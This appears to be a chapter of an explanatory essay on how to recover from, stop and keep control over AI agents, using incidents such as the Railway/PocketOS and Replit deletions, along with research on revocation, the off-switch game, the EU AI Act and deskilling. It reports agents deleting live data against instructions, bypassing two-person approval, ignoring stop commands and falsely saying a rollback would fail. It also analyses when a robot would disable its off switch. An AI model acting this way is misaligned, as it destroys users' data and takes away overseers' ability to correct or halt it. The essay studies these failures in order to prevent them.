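Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but he admits that the company hadn't made clear which to choose.

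The first reports described a permanent loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-incident register entry with an AI-written summary, recorded "significant data loss". But by April 27 Crane had announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored it 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

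Recovery was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to deletions of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool".

Other customers may not have been so lucky. On April 13, twelve days before Crane's post, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API and lost a live database. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any backup from Railway's own systems could help. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. Perhaps there was no usable copy of that volume. If there was, it was of little use to the customer unless support staff offered to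 look for it. Crane got that help after his post had drawn wide attention.

Something similar had happened at Replit, whose AI agent builds software for users. In July 2025, the agent deleted data from the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and got his data back.

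Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. In October, Palmer (2025) announced that Replit would also keep deleted databases for seven days. Separating the databases protects against an agent that mistakes a live database for a test one. Keeping deleted databases also helps when the agent knows a database is live and deletes it anyway.

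### Recovery must not depend on what failed

PocketOS's own backups were in the same place as the data, and a single command deleted both. Railway's disaster backups survived because they were stored elsewhere. Lemkin would have given up on his data if he had relied on the agent that deleted it to judge whether it was recoverable. Recovery should therefore not depend on anything the failure may have damaged, including the agent's judgement.

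The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024 shows what happens when computers can't recover from a bad update on their own. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates over the internet. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the fix.

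Technicians had to repair many of these machines by hand, starting each one in a special mode and deleting the faulty file. This took a few minutes per machine, so an organisation with 10,000 of them had weeks of work to divide among its technicians. Some disks were encrypted and needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

A staged release would have reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers, the update would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and the problem would have been obvious. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for updates of this kind.

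An organisation can check whether it could recover from a failure by listing everything it would need, such as the backup, the password, the network and the person who knows how to do it. It then asks whether the failure could also take away any of these. An agent that can delete the live data shouldn't have a password that also lets it delete the backups. If the instructions for restoring the company's network are stored on that network, someone should print them. A trial recovery is the best test, because it reveals anything the list missed.

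### How long an undo window should be

A 48-hour undo window is useful only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours. If the time it takes to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m hours, the chance of noticing within a window of w hours is

P = 1 − e^(−w/m)

If people take 24 hours on average to notice a mistake, a 48-hour undo window catches 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%, of mistakes. If they take 72 hours, it catches only 48.7%.

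| Window | Mean time to notice: 24 hours | Mean time to notice: 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| 48 hours | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The share of mistakes caught in time depends only on the ratio of the undo window, w, to the mean time to notice a mistake, m, so halving m has the same effect as doubling w. With a mean of 72 hours, either change would raise the share from 48.7% to 73.6%. Catching 95% of mistakes requires a window about three times the mean, or nine days here.

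A notification can be an easy way to shorten the time it takes to notice a deletion. The Railway employee who answered antjanlaban said that when someone deleted a volume through the website, the company sent an email with a link to restore it. The owner could then find out within minutes, even if nobody was using the data.

Under an exponential distribution, a mistake that has gone unnoticed for a week is as likely to come to light in the next hour as a new one. In practice, people notice within minutes that a booking system is down, but may not miss last year's tax records until the next audit. Suppose that people notice four out of five deletions after an hour on average, and the rest after 30 days on average. A 48-hour window then catches about 81% of them, and a seven-day window only 84%, because few of the slower discoveries happen in the extra five days. The organisation would do better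 to keep rarely used records recoverable for several months after they are deleted, or to have someone confirm each deletion.

Long recovery windows have drawbacks. Storage costs money, and a person who wants a company to erase her medical records doesn't want them to sit in its bin for a year. The window also fails if the agent can empty the bin. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and the agent shouldn't be able to speed up the destructive part.

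### What no mechanism restores

In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway's systems. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, state that the attacker decrypted stored settings in up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. These settings included keys to other services. The 48-hour delay on deletions did not protect them, because secrets can be copied without being deleted.

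A customer can replace a stolen access key so that the old one stops working, but this doesn't undo what anyone has already done with it. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*, stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. A refund can return that money, but if a thief has already read patients' records, neither a refund nor a new key can make them private again.

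Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo injuries. If a faulty program makes a hospital pump deliver ten times the right dose, a technician can restore the pump's settings in a minute, but the drug is already in the patient's blood. Doctors may be able to give an antidote, which compensates for the error much as cancelling a hotel booking does, but it comes too late if the patient's kidneys have already failed.

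Other people may also have acted on the mistake. Suppose an engineer's agent enters the wrong strength for a steel beam, and nobody notices until builders have put three floors on top of it. The engineer can restore the correct drawing from version history in seconds, but still has to strengthen the beam or take the floors down, and either would have cost less when only one floor was up. If the firm has sent the drawing to other building sites, it needs a record of who received it so that it can tell them to stop work.

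## Stopping the system and taking back its authority

Restoring a database does little good while the agent that damaged it is still running. Someone first has to stop the agent or take over its work. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The shop can intervene in four ways.

| Intervention | What the shop does | What this one needs in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends refunds while a clerk checks them, then lets the agent resume | A point at which the work can wait |
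| Override | Refuses one refund that the agent approved, and lets the agent carry on | A reason to think that this decision is wrong |
| Handover | Has a clerk answer the complaints herself | A clerk who can do the job and knows how far the agent has got |
| Revocation | Withdraws the agent's authority to pay refunds, including any it has passed on to other systems | A record of everything that holds this authority |

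All four also need information, time, access and a safe state to stop in. The clerk has to know that something is wrong, act before the money leaves, reach a control that works, and leave the accounts in order. A shop will hesitate to shut down the whole service over one doubtful refund, so it helps to have milder options.

People may lack information when they need it most. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about how agents fail. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and did not measure what people notice.

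### Forty-five actions in 90 seconds

An agent that acts every s seconds completes t/s actions in the t seconds a person takes to stop it. Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund every two seconds. The clerk takes 30 seconds to see an alert, 40 to work out what it means and 20 to reach the stop button. In those 90 seconds the agent pays 90/2 = 45 refunds, which total $1,800 at $40 each.

The shop may get that money back, but some actions are permanent. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent's irreversible actions are that common and occur at random, the chance of at least one among 45 actions is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. If the clerk has to stop ten such agents, they complete 450 actions and the chance rises to 97%.

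A faster clerk is only a partial solution. If she halves her reaction time, the agent still completes 22 actions before she stops it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed about nine seconds, so she would have been too late to stop that too. The shop could instead hold every action for 90 seconds, but a job of 100 steps would then take two and a half hours instead of about three minutes. Holding only the actions that nobody can undo makes more sense.

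### A safe place to stop

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something. A robot lifting a patient out of bed should lower her before it stops. The survey calls this kind of response a minimum-risk transition, and the right one depends on the task.

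Stopping software partway through a task can also lose data. An agent moving customer records to a new system might delete each record from the old system before writing it to the new one. If someone stops the agent between the deletion and the write, the record is in neither system. Designers can prevent this by marking the points at which the data is consistent and having the agent finish or reverse its current step before it stops.

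An orderly stop gives a malfunctioning system more time to act and relies on that system to end its own work properly. Some systems therefore need one control that lets them finish the current step and another that stops them immediately, for when continuing would be worse than leaving the step half done.

### What happened in 695 failures

People who try to stop an agent often find that the control available to them doesn't work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied public reports of such failures. They searched 3,754 records in two databases of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, for a tag that marks agents, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 candidates, including 29 duplicates. They checked the other 950 against the original news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm through its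 interaction with people.

The researchers sorted these incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also recorded the agent's autonomy, which they call low if a person was involved in each of its contributions (453 incidents) and high if it went ahead by itself between points of human involvement (242 incidents). Four of the 12 kinds of failure concern control and repair.

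| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| People could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| People tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| People couldn't undo the action, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

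A lack of time was overwhelmingly a problem of high autonomy. It affected 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that users can easily hand over authority but have almost no way to limit it. People often set limits by typing them into the same channel as their other instructions, as Lemkin did when he told Replit's agent to change nothing. The agent then weighs the prohibition against everything else it has been told. Removing a permission is more reliable. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card, which it could not have done if it had only been able to report prices.

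Even a real barrier won't stop an agent that inherits permission to bypass it. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned Kiro, a coding agent, to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed this rule. It deleted and recreated part of the system, which interrupted a service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

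When users did regain control, they generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the agent. A German man's Alexa speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. A director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI do what people intend, watched an agent delete her emails and ignore her repeated commands to stop. She had to end the program from her computer, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

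A delegator should therefore be able to stop the agent without relying on it to read and obey a message. For the shop, this could be a switch at the payment firm that blocks all refunds. The clerk needs to know where it is and have permission to use it, even when the manager is on holiday.

Stopping the agent also doesn't stop the actions it has already started. At an Australian telecommunications company, a program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The technicians already on the road had to be told separately. Wang and colleagues agree that designers have to prepare in advance for reversing actions.

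The 695 incidents show how control fails, but not how often, because journalists report dramatic cases and companies rarely publicise the failures they catch themselves. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 public cases in all. None of the 23 required a new category, though.

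All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but not whether one happens. Their data can't show whether lower autonomy prevents failures, because they include no successful runs for comparison. Closer supervision might prevent many failures and still leave some of every kind.

### Why cancelling a password isn't enough

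Suppose the shop's owner discovers at five in the afternoon that the agent is refunding people who never bought anything. She cancels its task, ends the program and revokes its password. But the agent has already queued 200 refunds with the payment firm, and these will still go out at midnight. It has also asked a second agent to send vouchers, and that agent will still send them because it has its own password.

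Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that each of the obvious steps falls short because an agent's authority can survive in anything that carries it forward, such as a delegated task, a queued message, a scheduled job, a reservation or a second password.

| What the owner sees | What has ended | What may still run |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms the cancellation | Perhaps only the task's active status | Work that the agent has passed to others |
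| The program exits | The program on that computer | Scheduled jobs and queued refunds |
| The password no longer works | New uses of that password | Passwords derived from it, and refunds that the payment firm has already accepted |
| The payment firm reports an empty queue | That firm's own outstanding work | A request on its way from another service |

Deleting everything the agent touched would be too crude. If the marketing manager uses the same voucher agent to send customers birthday vouchers, deleting the agent would stop her work too, but leaving it alone could let it send the bad vouchers under her authority.

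Zhu and Wang handle this by recording which authority each piece of work relies on. If A is the owner's authority and B is the marketing manager's, {A} or {B} means either is enough, while {A, B} means the work needs both. Withdrawing A ends any work that needs both. Work that could run on B alone may continue, but only after a new decision moves it to B, and only if the work stays the same and its effects don't spread further. The birthday vouchers pass this test, but the bad vouchers fail it because the marketing manager never had authority over complaints.

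On their account, the owner's authority has really ended only when five things hold:

1. A permanent record retires the old authority, so nobody can use it to issue or extend permissions. They call this the cut.
2. Every service that can carry out an action has put up a fence, which rejects any later request that relies on the old authority.
3. Every relevant action that a service accepted before its fence went up has a receipt, and can't lead to further actions.
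4. Every message that was travelling between services has exactly one final outcome. The receiving service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. All remaining work that relied on the old authority has ended or has moved to an authority that doesn't depend on it.

Authority has ended at a service only if the fence there came after the cut and after every action the service accepted under the old authority. If a payment firm is slow to put up its fence, an action can still get through after the cut. The fourth condition covers requests in transit. If the voucher agent reports that it has sent everything and the payment firm reports that it has received nothing, both may be right while a request is on its way. The list of messages sent therefore has to match the list of messages settled, item by item.

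The system then reports that the authority has ended, that it has not ended, or that its status is unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the status remains unknown, however long the owner waits. This is a sensible rule, because an owner who assumes that no answer means the authority has ended will stop checking.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea by scheduling an action and then trying to stop it. The action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in a run that made the cut but put up no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. All 17 tests came out as expected, but they used a simulated service and harmless records, so they show that the logic works but not that commercial services support it. The method requires a complete list of the services involved, and each one has to support it. It doesn't reverse anything that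 happened before the fences went up.

An organization that can't arrange all this can still give agents passwords that expire after 15 minutes unless someone renews them. This limits how long an agent keeps authority that someone forgot to revoke, as long as any passwords derived from the original also expire and services check the password when they act, not just when they accept the request.

The owner may not be the only one who controls an agent's access. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that act inside a user's account on someone else's platform. Users and developers have less reason to invest in useful agents if the platform can exclude any it likes, but an unconditional right to delegate may let agents impose risks on other people. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access only for certified agents, and one condition of certification is that the user can revoke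 the agent's authority. Their simulations use invented values, but the proposal would give developers a commercial reason to make revocation work.

### The off-switch game

These methods assume that the agent doesn't interfere with them. But an agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

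Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who knows which it is, and so blocks the action only when it is bad, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly, a robot does at least as well by deferring to that person as by any alternative. It does strictly better when it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad, because the person's decision gives it information it lacked.

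People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

When e is above 6/14, or about 0.43, this falls below 0 and the robot does better to switch itself off than to ask.

The result is more worrying when the robot is confident. The table uses the same gain and loss but varies the probability that the action is good.

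| Probability that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |

In the last two rows, a robot that doesn't defer acts without asking, which can mean disabling the off switch. A robot that is 99% sure would do this if it expected the person to be wrong more than once in 50 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the person is less likely to be wrong when more is at stake, but the pattern is the same. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

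Making a system more uncertain solves only part of the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong reason to defer but is too inefficient to be much use. For example, a shop gains little from an agent that asks about every refund.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) makes the result less reassuring. If the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have a reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, an agent may have seen proof of purchase that the clerk hasn't. If the clerk is likely to block a refund the agent knows is right, the agent may calculate that deferring to her would be worse for the shop.

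The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person, which a delegator may doubt when deciding to switch it off. Training agents to defer is worthwhile, but it is safer to put the off switch where the agent can't reach it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to stop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for welfare benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against relying on it too much and interpret its output. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with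 a "stop" button or something similar.

The article therefore covers most of what an intervention needs, including the safe state. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it also normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Kiro incident shows how such a rule can fail if software takes over a person's role in the process.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the rest, and that the duty of human oversight hasn't changed. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026),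 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and dismisses the amendments as mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time.

Other critics worry that the article will create control in name only. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about a system once a human reviews its work. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that the powers to override and stop a system depend on there still being time to use them. Most current tools can prove that somebody pressed "override", but far fewer can prove that the decision was still reversible then.

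For example, an official may overrule software that stopped a family's benefits, but if he does so three weeks later, the family has already missed the rent. An agency could test for this by planting a wrong decision and comparing how long the official takes to reverse it with how long it takes to do harm. If he takes three weeks and the harm takes one, the reversal comes too late to protect anyone, even though the agency has complied with the wording of the requirement.

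### Meaningful human control

Researchers and diplomats faced the same problem with autonomous weapons and began to ask for "meaningful human control" instead of mere human presence. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, apply the idea to AI in general and set out two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation.
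- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who is aware of their responsibility and accepts it.

Suppose software decides which patients leave intensive care, and a manager clicks "confirm" on each transfer without seeing the patients' records. She approves every decision, but nobody has meaningful control over them. If the software ignores a sudden change in a patient's health, the arrangement fails the tracking condition. If the manager believes the doctors are responsible and the doctors believe she is, it fails the tracing condition.

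The conditions can also hold when nobody has time to intervene. A car's automatic emergency brake acts faster than the driver can, so giving the driver a veto over each use would make it useless. People control it by deciding in advance when it should engage, how to test it and who is responsible for it. An override is therefore not always the right safeguard, but someone should still be able to take the brake out of service if it starts engaging for no reason.

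Methnani and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, in which a person can take over some or all of a system and later give control back. At the shop, the clerk could take over refunds above $100 and leave the rest to the agent, though this works only if she is ready to take over. Users in the 695 incidents often lacked this kind of control between full delegation and shutdown.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plan, its tools and the risks of each step, and over time she pays less attention and loses the skills she needs. The rules specify what overseers must be able to do, but contain little about whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

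They also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training on those approvals could make agents better at getting approval without making them better at the work. The loop is a hypothesis, but it is a reason for developers to check a sample of approvals independently before training on them.

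Several of their remedies change the decision the person faces. An agent can offer a choice between several actions instead of one to accept or reject. It can also finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, which is safe if the changes take effect only after she approves them, as at Railway. An organisation can also make sure that the person who approves the work doesn't gain if it goes through.

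Some people object that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and users' own accounts, and they didn't test how well people supervise agents after a year of practice. Others object that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that even a good agent has to serve users whose needs conflict.

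### Waymo's freeway suspension

People can withdraw only part of a delegation. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them.

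The department added a restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but left the rest of the service alone. Although the order covered only California, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

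A complete ban would have been harder to justify. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company keeps changing its software and cars, so their past record may not show how safe they are now. But if the 82% figure is even roughly right, taking the cars off city streets would probably have led to more injuries.

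The department could limit the suspension to freeways because it could separate them from other roads, and because most trips can still be made on city streets, though more slowly. It would be much harder to suspend an ability that the cars use everywhere, such as recognising pedestrians.

The case also shows how hard it is to decide when to hand authority back. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused its freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. This time the restriction will stay until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In the meantime, passengers can still take the freeway with a human driver, as long as enough people still drive taxis.

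## Keeping people able to notice errors and take over

Anyone who takes over from a machine must still be able to do its job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this hard to guarantee. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the machine and handle the rare cases it can't. But operators learn to handle difficult cases by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

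Suppose an operator at a chemical plant used to adjust the temperature of a tank 50 times a shift, and so knew how quickly it heated up. He now does it only twice a year, when the automatic controller fails. Something unusual is probably happening then, so he needs more skill than he used to, although lack of practice has left him with less.

Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. She also cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that would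 be unsafe, although nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults.

### Automation bias

Operators who have the necessary skills may still fail to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to respond to an engine fire by shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. 75% of the pilots followed the checklist, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

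People can also make mistakes by waiting for a machine to prompt them. A pilot may let the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish users who don't look at contrary evidence from users who see it and still follow the machine. A rule that pilots must check the instruments could help those who don't look, but not those who trust the machine more than the instruments. Experience doesn't reliably protect people against these errors. In one study of mammograms, less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but in a study of pilots, the experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged.

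People can accept a wrong output without being biased. The Dutch tax officials who saw only a label had no contrary evidence to ignore. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a system's good advice after seeing it make an error. Training therefore has to help people tell good advice from bad, because teaching them simply to distrust the system would lead them to reject good advice too.

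### Why people do worse without the machine

When people do worse after losing a machine's help, the remedy depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | An accountant has forgotten how to close the books by hand | Refresher practice |
| Skill never acquired | A new accountant has only ever used the software | Full training |
| Lower effort | An accountant knows how to check the books but no longer does it carefully | Feedback, or a task that requires attention |
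| Missing tool | A skilled accountant is slower without a spreadsheet | More time, or another tool |

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* warns against mistaking the effect of taking a tool away for harm caused by having used it. A fair test compares people who have used the tool with similar people who haven't, and gives neither group the tool during the test.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

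The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

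In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

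The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, which could happen if their earlier rates were high partly by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

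The study also cannot distinguish lost skill from lower effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. This seems more likely than the doctors forgetting within three months how to recognise an adenoma, but nobody tested it.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

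| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69, below that range, so the trial is evidence against a lasting fall as large as Poland's. But the two studies measured slightly different things, and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had no reason to get worse.

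Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the trial included no colonoscopies without AI during the months the doctors were using it, so it can't show whether their skill fell and recovered or never fell. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

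### Airline pilots

The classic study of pilots found that they retained manual skills better than mental ones. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

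This looks like lost skill, but the researchers hadn't tested the same pilots years earlier, so some may never have been good at these tasks. Sixteen pilots are also too few to show how common the problem is. The result is still useful for planning drills, because a pilot who lands smoothly by hand may be unable to work out where the aircraft is.

### People who learn with an AI

Beginners may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes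 writing questions to the assistant.

The developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned how to fix them by having to do it. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Four developers who only had it write code scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. Since they chose how to use the AI, the better scorers may have been more interested in learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap lasts.

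*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program themselves and another with an AI's help. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20% faster. Since the same people did better on their own code, they lacked knowledge of the AI-assisted program rather than general programming skill, and they would need that knowledge to repair it. The programs were tiny, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be in a big system.

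*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported study, but it is weaker evidence. In this MIT study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and was worst at quoting from its own essays. In a fourth session, 18 people returned and swapped conditions. Former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose when they wrote unaided, but not to the level of the people who had worked without tools, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*.

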